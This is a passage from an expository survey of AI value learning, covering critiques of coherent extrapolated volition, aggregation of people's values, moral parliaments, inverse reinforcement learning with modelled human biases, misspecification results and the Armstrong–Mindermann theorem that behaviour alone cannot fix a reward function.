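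People may also fail to converge. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises CEV for its strong assumptions about convergence and coherence. Yudkowsky also worried that most people might converge on something cruel. If only 20% of humanity cared about fairness, the other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent conscious beings and torture them, since allowing it would not harm the majority. They might also vote to exclude the 20% from later decisions.

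He called this a real possibility but refused to build in rights that would prevent it. He expected to get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten, and he thought that programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world. The programmers could still refuse to switch the system on. He would have let them try perhaps three versions, such as one that extrapolated from an idealised human with an initial push towards altruism, before they had to rethink the whole approach.

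A more limited defence is that CEV needs agreement only on the matters it acts on. Arbital's example is that nearly all extrapolated humans might want not to be turned into paperclips, even if they disagreed about everything else. This would be enough for a system that prevented disasters, but much less help to one that has to decide what kind of future to build.

### Evolutionary debunking

Dale and Saad raise a problem that would remain even if everyone converged. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. *Evolutionary debunking arguments* treat values the same way. Natural selection favoured values that helped people's ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. Some of these arguments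 target particular values, such as the preference for one's own species, and others target all of morality.

People who knew more would know about these arguments, so the arguments could change what a CEV system extrapolates. Someone might stop favouring humans over other animals after learning that the attitude comes from tribal instincts. Many philosophers would welcome that change, but the same reasoning might also lead the person to give up any special concern for friends and family, a concern that Dale and Saad suggest is probably justified. An argument against all values would undermine even the designers' reasons for choosing CEV, since that choice is a value judgment.

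Philosophers dispute whether the arguments work. Some object that similar reasoning would discredit beliefs that have nothing to do with morality. Others hold that moral truth depends on human attitudes, in which case evolution helped determine the truth by shaping those attitudes, rather than hiding it. Dale and Saad reply that even if moral truth is whatever people would accept after reflecting with full information, evidence about a value's origin still counts against it if people would drop the value on learning where it came from.

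They advise that AI systems should err on the side of changing their values too little. A powerful system that wrongly abandons a value could do permanent damage, whereas people can correct a missed improvement later. This caution makes sense while nobody can check a machine's moral reasoning, but a system that follows the advice will keep some of the errors that CEV was supposed to remove.

### Three choices that designers cannot delegate

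Baum argued that before a system can learn from many people's values, its designers must make three choices: who has *standing*, meaning whose views count; how to *measure* those views; and how to *aggregate* them into one view that the system can act on. Designers can't leave these choices to the system, because it would need a rule for making them. He compared this to women gaining the vote in the United States, a question men decided because they were the ones who could already vote.

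Baum used self-driving cars to illustrate standing, the question of whose values count. A car that learns from its passengers may drive fast, because they get the benefit while everyone else shares the pollution. A study he cited found that how designers program such a car can change its energy use per mile by 13%. CEV counts all living humans, but this is also a choice. Someone has to decide whether to count children, violent criminals, future generations and animals. Robots that manage livestock might treat the animals very differently if the animals' interests counted along with the farmers'. If AI systems counted too, their owners could outvote everyone else by copying them.

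How people's values are measured matters because those values are not consistent. Baum cited a review of 41 studies that tried to measure how much less people value a benefit if it comes later. The estimated discount rates ranged from −6%, which means valuing the future more than the present, to infinity, which means not valuing the future at all. Some of the variation came from the types of benefit the researchers asked about, but much of it seemed to come from their methods. The same problem arises for a car that learns from its owner, if she is an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. The car will learn to speed from her driving, but to save energy from her answers about how people ought to drive.

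Aggregation can fail even when the system has measured every view perfectly. Suppose three people rank three options as follows:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | C |
| Y | B | C | A |
| Z | C | A | B |

If two of three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, majority voting gives no consistent ranking. Weighing strong wishes against weak ones, as Yudkowsky's rule does, can produce one. But the designers then need a common scale for the strength of different people's wishes, and a rule for people who say that no gain could justify giving up something they hold sacred.

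Yudkowsky had conceded part of this in 2004, when he wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He hoped that people's extrapolated wishes would later correct a poor starting rule. Baum's voting example shows why they might not, since the people a rule leaves out have no say in changing it. Baum concluded that designers who have a system learn from society impose less of their own views but still impose some, so they have to defend their choices as ethical decisions.

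A follow-up, Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers what people might do if they knew that a machine would follow society's combined values. They could try to change those values, or to change who belongs to society through fertility policy or genocide.

### A parliament of moral theories

Designers may be unsure about ethics even when they know whose views count. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik distinguish combining moral considerations from combining different people's views. FHI researchers worked on the first problem. Bostrom (2009) suggested that someone who is unsure which moral theory is true should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates. He called the idea a metaphor that was "a bit under-determined" but seemed to get things roughly right.

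*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021), an FHI technical report, develops the idea that the right choice for a person unsure which moral theory is true is the one an imagined parliament would reach. Each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. Newberry and Ord preferred *proportional chances voting*, in which an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning.

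Suppose you give 60% probability to a theory on which only humans matter and 40% to one on which animals matter equally. The parliament must decide on a hospital and on a ban on factory farming, and the two theories' delegates disagree on both. For the humans-only delegates, winning on the hospital is worth 10 and winning on farming is worth 1. For the other delegates, these values are reversed.

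Under majority rule, the humans-only delegates win both votes and have no reason to compromise. Under proportional chances voting, the humans-only delegates can expect 0.6 × 11 = 6.6, and the animal delegates can expect 0.4 × 11 = 4.4. If the two sides agree that each decides the question it cares about more, each gets 10 for certain. Both sides gain from the deal, so the minority theory affects the result even though it could never win a majority.

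The deal only requires each side to compare the two questions by its own theory, so nobody has to say how much a unit of value on one theory is worth on the other. But the result depends on which questions come up together and on the rules for how delegates may bargain. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) uses the mathematics of bargaining to make those rules precise.

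Dale and Saad proposed building an actual parliament out of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. They hoped that an argument that misled one system would fail to persuade at least one other. They suggested testing this with three copies of GPT-4, a leading language model in 2023, trained to respond as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties, and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would show the copies invented evidence that evolution alone explains the belief that early death is bad. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person did not exist. The parliament would pass the test if at least one copy refused.

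The design's safety depends on how much its members differ. Three copies of one model may share the same weaknesses, even if each has learned to express a different outlook. The design also assumes that doing nothing is usually safe, which Dale and Saad admit is false for a system driving on a motorway.

### People with different beliefs

People who share a machine may disagree about facts as well as values. Andrew Critch, a researcher at CHAI, examined this case in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Suppose Ana, who owned the drink-making robot, now shares it with a housemate, Ben. The robot can do 100 minutes of chores a day, and each housemate values *x* minutes of help at ln *x*. Ana thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 90%, Ben thinks it is 30%, and they know that they disagree.

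An arrangement is *Pareto-optimal* if no other arrangement would be better for one of them without being worse for the other, with each person judging by their own beliefs. Such an arrangement can be found by choosing starting weights *w* and maximising

*w*₁ × (Ana's expected value) + *w*₂ × (Ben's expected value)

where each expected value uses that person's own probabilities. When the robot sees whether it has rained, only the possibilities that match what it saw still matter. In each person's part of the sum, those possibilities carry the probability that this person gave them. The robot therefore acts as if it had updated the weights by the rule

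new weight ∝ old weight × probability the person gave to what happened

Ana and Ben start with equal weights. If it rains, Ana's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Ben's becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Rescaling them to add up to one gives 0.75 and 0.25, so Ana gets 75 minutes of help and Ben gets 25. If it stays dry, the rescaled weights are 0.125 and 0.875, so Ben gets most of the help.

This amounts to a bet on the weather, and both Ana and Ben favor it before they know the outcome. By Ana's probabilities, it gives her an expected value of 4.14, compared with 3.91 for a fixed split of 50 minutes each. By Ben's, it gives him 4.10. A machine that kept its weights fixed would therefore leave both of them worse off by their own estimates.

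The drawback is that people who predict badly lose influence. After five independent observations that were each three times as likely under Ana's beliefs as under Ben's, her weight would be 243 times his. Ben may be badly informed through no fault of his own, and he needs the robot's help as much as before. CEV would avoid much of this by correcting both people's factual beliefs before combining their wishes, but that would rule out a bet that they both want.

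### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

Some critics reject the assumption that a machine should learn preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues called this assumption part of a "preferentist" approach. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as combining three claims: that preferences adequately represent what people value, that being rational means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that matching AI systems to preference data makes them safe.

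Someone choosing between a distant job and an old friendship may have no settled ranking of the two for a machine to discover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, rather than people's preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A tutoring system, for example, would help a student learn even when the student would rather have the answers.

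Smart and colleagues tried to measure how common the preferentist approach is. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential alignment papers, most of them about training AI systems with human feedback, and kept the 94 that dealt with value alignment. They judged that 79% of these neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% did not say whose values they meant.

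The 82% figure is the more reliable of the first two. Pairs of raters agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 75% of the time on whether it defined values, which is not much better than chance given how lopsided the answers were. The choice of sample also makes the conclusion more likely, because methods that train on human feedback nearly always collect preferences. The figures describe that literature well, but we can learn little from them about proposals such as CEV, which reject people's present preferences as a final guide.

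One defense of preferences, which Dale and Saad offer, is that they often have moral content. A person can prefer that others keep their promises, so a learner could collect people's principles and record them as preferences. This answers the charge that preferences are always selfish or shallow, but it doesn't address the objection that some values have no consistent ranking.

Other defenders claim less for the method. Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 paper by Leike and co-authors, who describe their approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" provided that people can supply enough feedback. They also quote OpenAI researchers who wrote in 2023 that nobody needs to settle the philosophy of human values before aligning an AI that does research well enough to avoid catastrophe. Both positions are reasonable for a system that does limited work under supervision, but they would not justify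 letting a system use learned preferences to decide humanity's long-term future.

Researchers have also begun to learn several value systems within one society instead of a single average. Suppose 70 people want short answers from an assistant and 30 want long ones. A method that assumes they all share one reward function will infer a mild preference for short answers that none of them has. Poddar and colleagues (2024) had a model infer a hidden description of each user from a few of that user's choices, so it could predict different rewards for different people. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) learned a separate reward function for each group, then trained an assistant to do as well as possible for whichever group was worst off.

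The choice of rule can change which length the assistant chooses. Suppose each group values its favourite length at 1, a medium answer at 0.6 and the opposite length at 0. Short answers have the highest average value, at 0.7, but are worth nothing to the 30 people who prefer long ones. An assistant that protected the worst-off group would choose medium answers, because everyone values them at 0.6. However, that rule ignores group size, so one person with unusual tastes would get as much protection as a group of a million.

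## Inferring values by modelling human error

A system has to find out what each person values before it can combine different people's values. Yudkowsky's scheme relied on a model of each person's mind detailed enough to correct that person's mistakes, and nobody can build one. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman tried a much smaller version of the task, limited to a few simple choices and specific mistakes that psychologists have documented.

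The noisily rational rule can't account for such mistakes, because it implies that the more often people choose something, the more they value it. Suppose someone smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A learner that uses the rule can treat an occasional cigarette as a random slip, but not a daily one, so it infers that the person prefers smoking. It will also predict the person's behaviour accurately, so its designers may never notice the mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* proposes building specific errors into the learner's model of the person, then inferring the errors and the preferences together.

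### A model of temptation

The model covers two kinds of error. One is false belief, as when someone walks to a restaurant without knowing it has closed. The other is *time inconsistency*, making a plan and later abandoning it even though nothing has changed except the time.

A standard account of time inconsistency is *hyperbolic discounting*. A person who discounts hyperbolically multiplies the value of a reward by

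1 / (1 + *kd*)

where *d* is the delay before the reward arrives and *k* is how strongly the person discounts. This factor falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. It explains why someone might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, the same person changes their mind and takes the $100.

For example, suppose an agent with *k* = 1 values a doughnut at 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 10. The route to the café passes a doughnut shop. The shop is three steps from the start and the café is four.

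| Where the agent is | Doughnut | Café meal |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 / (1 + 3) = 1.5 | 10 / (1 + 4) = 2 |
| At the doughnut shop | 6 / (1 + 0) = 6 | 10 / (1 + 1) = 5 |

The agent sets out for the café but gives in at the doughnut shop. An agent that discounted by a constant fraction for each step would not change its mind. If every step of delay cut a reward's value by a fifth, the café would be worth a third more than the doughnut shop both at the start and when the agent reached the shop.

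A hyperbolic discounter's behaviour also depends on whether it foresees its own change of mind. A *naive* agent assumes that it will still want the café when it reaches the doughnut shop, so it takes the route past the shop and gives in. A *sophisticated* agent knows that it would give in and plans around this. If a detour that avoids the shop adds one step, the café is worth 10/6, or about 1.67, at the start, which is more than the doughnut's 1.5, so the sophisticated agent takes the detour. If the detour adds two steps, the café is worth only 1.43, and the agent goes directly to the doughnut shop.

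In the full model, agents choose by the noisily rational rule, also called *softmax*, but the value of each action includes the discount:

value of an action at delay *d* = *U* / (1 + *kd*) + expected value of what follows, from delay *d* + 1

Here *U* is the immediate utility of the action. To work out what follows, the agent has to predict its own later choices. The naive agent predicts them using delays measured from the present. The sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero at each future choice, because it will measure delays from that moment when it makes the choice. An agent with incomplete knowledge also averages over the states it thinks possible and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule as it observes more.

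The learner then considers many possible agents. Each has its own utilities, initial beliefs, discount rate *k*, noise level α and type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all). The learner gives each one a probability by the same rule that Ana's robot used:

P(agent | actions) ∝ P(actions | agent) × P(agent)

The result is a *joint posterior*, a probability for every combination of preferences, beliefs and biases. It shows how conclusions about one depend on conclusions about another. If the learner sees an agent walk towards the café and then turn into the doughnut shop, it infers that the agent is either very noisy or naive. If the agent is naive, it must value the café meal more than the doughnut, because it set out for the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnut. These limits put the value of the café meal between 7.5 and 12.

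An agent's false beliefs can also explain its behaviour. Suppose an agent takes the long way to the café, past a noodle shop that is closed. It may have been avoiding doughnuts, or it may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The learner keeps both possibilities, and gives noodles a high value only in the one where the agent believed the shop was open.

### Three experiments with human judges

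Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had no way to check the true preferences of an imaginary agent in a grid, so they compared the model's inferences with people's. They assumed that people are good at judging what others want in simple, familiar situations.

In one experiment, 120 people saw two episodes that suggested an agent liked the café best, and they knew that the agent had accurate information. They then saw it either give in at the doughnut shop or take the long way round, and rated several explanations from 1 to 3. People who saw the agent stop for a doughnut rated giving in to temptation highest, and people who saw the detour rated avoiding temptation highest. Explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk scored lower.

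In another experiment, people wrote their own explanations without the background information; 31 saw the agent give in and 40 saw the detour. The researchers sorted the answers into categories that matched parts of the model, such as "did not know the nearer doughnut shop was open". In both cases, the model and the participants had the same top three explanations, and both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation. The model ranks temptation lower because temptation explains the behaviour only if the utilities fall in a narrow range, like the one from 7.5 to 12 above, while the other explanations work for many different utilities.

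The last experiment tested whether a learner can infer that someone prefers the option they choose less often. Fifty people saw three episodes. The agent ate doughnuts in two of them, and in the other it went to the café by the long route that avoided the doughnut shop. A learner that doesn't model time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. The new model assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, and 54% of participants agreed that the agent preferred it.

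The 54% figure is weak evidence. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but if each of the 50 people gave one yes-or-no answer, the usual 95% margin is about 14 points. The result is consistent with an even split, or with most people thinking that the agent preferred doughnuts. It still shows that many people don't assume that what someone chooses most often is what they value most.

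A deeper limit of the experiments is that they compare the model with human guesses, which can show that the model reasons somewhat as people do, but not that either is right. The researchers also designed the grid to produce the same errors they had built into the model, whereas real behaviour can have many other explanations. They called the work a first step and said the field needed more realistic settings and a better standard than human judgment. The paper does show that a learner can, in principle, separate a bias from a preference when it has the right description of the bias.

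### When the learner assumes the wrong errors

The main objection is that the description will be wrong. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between the model a learner assumes and the way a person or the world really works. Evans himself set out the problem in a 2017 post with the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt.

Steinhardt and Evans first showed how much the choice of model matters. They simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. The work has a disutility of 1, and the learner has to infer how much she values finishing. A perfectly rational person would either do the task on the first day or never do it, since waiting gains nothing. After six days of delay, a learner that assumes rational choice with random noise therefore becomes very confident that Alice values finishing at less than 1. When she finally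 does the work, this learner attributes all her behavior to noise and returns to roughly the belief it started with. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she values finishing so little.

Adding procrastination to the model fixes this case, but there are many others. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew this may infer that they like walking. A learner that doesn't account for forgetting may infer that someone who keeps resetting their password enjoys it. Even deciding what counts as an action requires a theory of the person. If a pilot is attacked and hits back by reflex, a learner has to decide whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values, but it can't observe the mental processes that would determine this.

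Long-term plans also make it hard to infer what people value. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the plan but gets some details wrong might mispredict two days, and so score worse than the first model, which is completely wrong about what the person wants. This error matters when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the first model will predict that the person ignores it and carries on with the boring work.

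Finer detail might expose the mistake, because people study differently for an exam than for fun. Steinhardt and Evans thought this reasonable but pointed to a discouraging precedent. Linguists expected programs that represent grammatical structure to predict text better than programs that treat text as a plain sequence of words, but the simpler programs did better. The data may also lack the necessary detail. Internet companies mostly hold short records of many people, and their longer records cover only online activity. Such a record might show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or the job that followed.

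### Learning the errors from data

If designers can't list every human error in advance, a system might learn them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Most people would recognise the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A system that modelled only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant that acted on this inference could delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

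Shah and colleagues treated behaviour as the product of a reward function and a *planner*, the process that turns what someone wants into what they do, including any errors. They represented the planner as a neural network and trained it on examples. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had proved in 2018 that the planner and the reward function can't both be inferred from behaviour alone, so the researchers had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person's reward function is known for some of those tasks or that the person is close to rational. In the near-rational version, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted it to fit the observed behaviour.

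The researchers tested the idea on simulated people in random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that gave rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people were naive or sophisticated discounters. Others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them, or perfectly rational. Every type also had a version that made random errors. Each learner saw 8,000 examples of behaviour. The researchers then measured how well a perfect planner would do if it pursued the rewards the learner had inferred, as a percentage of the best possible score.

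| Simulated person | Assumes perfect rationality | Assumes noisy rationality | Learns planner, some rewards known | Learns planner, assumes near-rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Naive discounter with random errors | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Overconfident with random errors | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
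| Average of all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. But without the initial training on a perfect planner or any known rewards, the average fell to 2.6%, because nothing stopped the network from interpreting a person's pursuit of a reward as an attempt to avoid it.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the gain from learning people's biases. All four methods in the table used a neural network that could only approximate planning. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planner and assumed perfect rationality, the score for perfectly rational people rose to 98.1%.

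Their full results support this only for people who make no random errors. For those people, the exact planner scored between 87% and 99%, even when they had a bias that it ignored. But it often failed badly for people who made random errors, scoring 8.7% when they were otherwise rational. Its average over all 12 types of people was 71.9%, well below both methods that learned the planner. The experiment didn't include an exact planner that allowed for random errors, which would have been the fairest comparison. The 2019 experiment also used simulated people with one bias each, while real people have many biases that may change from task to task.

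### How small mistakes become large ones

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, two computer scientists at Oxford, studied mathematically whether a nearly correct model of human error would give nearly correct values. They considered a learner with unlimited data on how a person behaves in every situation. The learner searches for a reward function that would produce this behaviour if its assumptions about the person were true. Skalse and Abate then asked how wrong those assumptions could be before the inferred reward function became unreliable.

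In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) found that how much a person can depart from the learner's model of them without misleading the learner depends on the model. A learner that assumes perfect rationality can't tolerate any departure from it. A learner that assumes noisy rationality is safer, because it will identify the best policy correctly as long as the person tries every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often. To rank all the other policies correctly as well, it needs the person to follow the noisily rational rule exactly, but it can be wrong about α, the noise parameter.

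This is consistent with the earlier example, where Ana's robot became overconfident by assuming the wrong α, because that robot had observed only one cup of tea. With unlimited observations, a wrong α would make it misjudge only how strongly Ana prefers tea, not whether she does.

The guarantee for noisy rationality doesn't cover smokers or procrastinators, who regularly fail to choose what is best for them. Evans and his co-authors wanted to model these people.

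Skalse and Abate also found that none of the standard models can tolerate a wrong discount rate or wrong assumptions about what actions lead to. The discount rate matters because some changes to a reward function have no effect on behaviour at one rate but a large effect at another. This sensitivity is surprising because researchers often choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily.

For example, suppose a learner assumes that a person values each step at 90% of the one before. Take any reward function and add 900 for stepping into the garden, subtract 100 for each further step spent there, and subtract 1,000 for the step that leaves it. Someone who goes in and comes straight out gains 900 and loses 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so the additions cancel, as they do for longer visits. A person with this discount rate would behave the same way with or without the additions, so the learner could not determine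 from any observation whether to include them. But if the person's real rate is 91%, the additions give a short visit a net reward of 900 − 910 = −10. A system that used the learned rewards with the correct rate would keep the person out of the garden for no reason. Multiplying the additions by a thousand would make the penalty a thousand times larger, and the learner still could not detect them.

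The 2022 results counted any difference in the ranking of policies, however small, as a failure. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the size of the error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They proved that if the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or about what actions lead to, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5. The widely varying estimates in the review that Baum cited suggest that the discount rate would be hard to get exactly right.

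They also proved that, for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards, including noisy rationality, a tiny error in the observed behaviour can produce an inferred reward function that is almost the opposite of the true one. For example, if α = 2 and tea is worth 0.01 more to Ana than coffee, she makes tea 50.5% of the time. If coffee is worth 0.01 more, she makes tea 49.5% of the time. A small miscount could reverse the conclusion, but this would hardly matter to Ana, who barely cares which drink she gets. The theorem is less alarming than it first appears because the scale ignores how strongly people feel.

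The results about discount rates are more troubling, but they describe the worst case. They rule out a guarantee that a learner will succeed, but don't show that it will usually fail. A sensible learner would consider enormous rewards and penalties for visiting a garden very unlikely, and Skalse and Abate acknowledged that restricting the possible reward functions may remove some of the bad cases. But the restriction must not exclude the true reward function, which designers don't know. Skalse and Abate also left open whether the theorem about discount rates extends to hyperbolic discounting. They advised checking learned rewards carefully, combining behaviour with other kinds of evidence, and using systems that allow for errors in what they have learned.

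### When mistakes are informative

People's values can be easier to infer from decisions they might get wrong. A person who always makes the obviously correct choice reveals little about how they would weigh one harm against another. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) uses the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. If the tests were always conclusive, every doctor would treat the same patients. When the tests leave doubt, a doctor who treats anyone with at least a 20% chance of a heart attack shows that they consider a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

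Laidlaw and Russell proved that an observer can estimate this threshold to any precision, given enough cases close to it, and that halving the error takes about twice as many decisions. Under some conditions, the observer can recover the exact trade-off even if the doctor ignores part of the evidence. The proofs cover only single yes-or-no decisions, and the observer has to know the true probabilities the doctor faced.

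A person's biases can also help a learner infer their values. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a grid with a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever rewards lie beyond it. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, revealing their preference. This helps the learner only if it knows the person is an optimist.

People also often make mistakes because they are still finding out what they like. Someone new to films may try several genres before settling on thrillers, and the early choices are poor evidence of their tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer about such a person's tastes without seeing how much they enjoyed each film. The answer depends on how the person learns.

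One way to model human error is to treat the person as a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss from not always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can do almost as well by copying the person's most recent choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the person's, or at most 1 more for each situation if the best choice varies with the situation.

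But the observer can't be sure of learning anything else about the person's preferences. Suppose the person only ever watches thrillers. They may like every genre equally, or they may hate everything except thrillers. Both fit the behaviour, so no method of inference can rule out a large error, however long the observer watches. A system that recommended only thrillers would do well enough, but if thrillers became unavailable, it would have no basis for choosing another genre.

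The other possibility is someone whose estimates of their own tastes become accurate over time, but who keeps choosing with random noise. These continuing mistakes show how much the person likes the options they usually reject. The observer counts how often the person picks each option and works backwards through the noisily rational rule. If Ana ends up making tea 88% of the time and coffee 12%, and α = 2, the difference in value is

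(ln 0.88 − ln 0.12) / 2 ≈ 1

Ana's early experiments matter less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if she learns fast enough, the observer's average error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred times as many choices would cut it to about a tenth. The bound is much weaker when the person almost never picks some options. They also conjectured a similar guarantee for how closely the observer's estimates reproduce the person's pattern of choices.

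This result has no experimental support, and it requires the observer to know α. It also works only if the remaining mistakes are random. With each cigarette, a learner applying the method to a smoker would become more confident that the person likes smoking. Abdel Sadek and colleagues said they had not yet dealt with more realistic limits on human reasoning.

### Values that people never act on

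Even with a perfect model of human error, a system could learn values only from the behaviour people show. Most people have never found a scorpion in their bedroom, so a system can't learn from their actions that they would object to one. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes inferring such values from a person's other values. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would rather not find a scorpion in his bedroom, because the cousin presumably values his health.

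In this account, the value of an outcome is its worth for its own sake plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things they value. Suppose Miriam gives having flu a value of −10 and thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Her expected value is −2 without the vaccine and −0.5 with it, so being vaccinated is worth 1.5 to her. If she thought she was already immune, it would be worth nothing. An ordinary IRL system that observed her getting the injection might instead infer that she values vaccination for its own sake, and it would have no basis for inferring that she wants to avoid flu.

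de Font-Reaulx argues that this structure makes human values much less complex than researchers such as Yudkowsky suppose. It does reduce how much a system has to learn from behaviour, and it works for disasters that have never happened, which nobody could have shown an attitude towards. However, his examples all depend on health and safety, which nearly everyone values. A system would still have to learn what people value for its own sake, and the list that Arbital quotes suggests that there are many such things. A mistake about one of them would spread to every value that the system derived from it. He tested none of this in an experiment.

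He also leaves open whether a system should serve a value that rests on a false belief, as when someone wants to smoke only because they think it is harmless.

Steinhardt and Evans gave a harder case, in which correcting the person's beliefs might not help. Bob is a long-term smoker who would continue even if a completely effective treatment for his addiction existed, perhaps because he is in denial about his health or convinced that he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking and the theory that he is addicted but doesn't value it both predict what he will do in almost any situation. We therefore can't tell which is right by collecting more data, even from an endless series of imagined situations. People decide such cases using what they know about addiction, which is hard to turn into formal assumptions. One suggestion is to give more weight to choices that people make after long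 thought, expert advice or a trial period, but somebody would still have to decide which of Bob's choices meet that standard.

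## The claim that behaviour cannot reveal values, and Armstrong's alternative

The behaviour of Bob the smoker fits two opposite theories of what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the same problem arises for everyone. A machine can explain anything a person does with any reward function, provided it can also choose the planner that turns rewards into behaviour. They did this work at FHI and presented it in 2018 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They also argued that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, but gave weaker support for that claim.

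### The older ambiguities

Researchers had known since the first papers on IRL that behaviour does not single out one reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann credit Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh with sorting the known difficulties into two kinds in 2016.

One kind of ambiguity is in the scale of the rewards. If Ana always picks the better drink, she behaves the same way whether tea is worth 1 and coffee 0, or tea is worth 30 and coffee 10. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves her ranking of the options unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless for a machine that only needs to know what she would choose.

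The other kind of ambiguity comes from seeing too little. If there is no coffee in the house, we can't tell how Ana feels about coffee from the fact that she drinks tea. Observing her in other kitchens would help. In principle, an observer who saw her optimal behaviour under every possible rule about what each action leads to could remove this ambiguity completely.

That remedy assumes that Ana behaves optimally. If she might be making mistakes, there is a further ambiguity, and observing her in more kitchens may not remove it.

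### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Suppose a machine knows Bob's whole policy, including what he would do in situations that will never arise. It can already predict him perfectly, so it has nothing left to learn by watching him. Its remaining task is to split the policy π into a reward function R and a planner *p* such that

*p*(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem says that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes this equation true.

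The proof pairs an arbitrary reward function with a planner that produces Bob's policy whatever reward function it receives. The pair fits Bob's behaviour exactly. Since this works for every reward function, his behaviour can't rule any of them out.

Here are four accounts of why Bob smokes whenever someone offers him a cigarette.

| Account of Bob | Reward for smoking | Reward for declining | Planner |
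|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, loves smoking | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Perfectly anti-rational, hates smoking | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Smokes whatever the rewards are |
| Tempted against his own wish | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward, unless he has a craving |

All four accounts predict the same behaviour, although most people would consider only the first and the last, and would hesitate between them. The accounts differ in the help they recommend. A machine that accepted the first would keep Bob supplied with cigarettes, while one that accepted the last would help him to quit. A machine that accepted the anti-rational account would also help him to quit, but it would take away his friends, his job and everything else he has chosen as well.

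More evidence doesn't eliminate any of these accounts, because each can be made more detailed to fit it. Suppose Bob stops smoking when he takes a new drug that removes cravings. This fits the temptation account, but it also fits the first account if Bob loves cigarettes when he has a craving and dislikes them when he doesn't, since a reward function can depend on his own condition. The anti-rational account fits too, with the signs of those rewards reversed.

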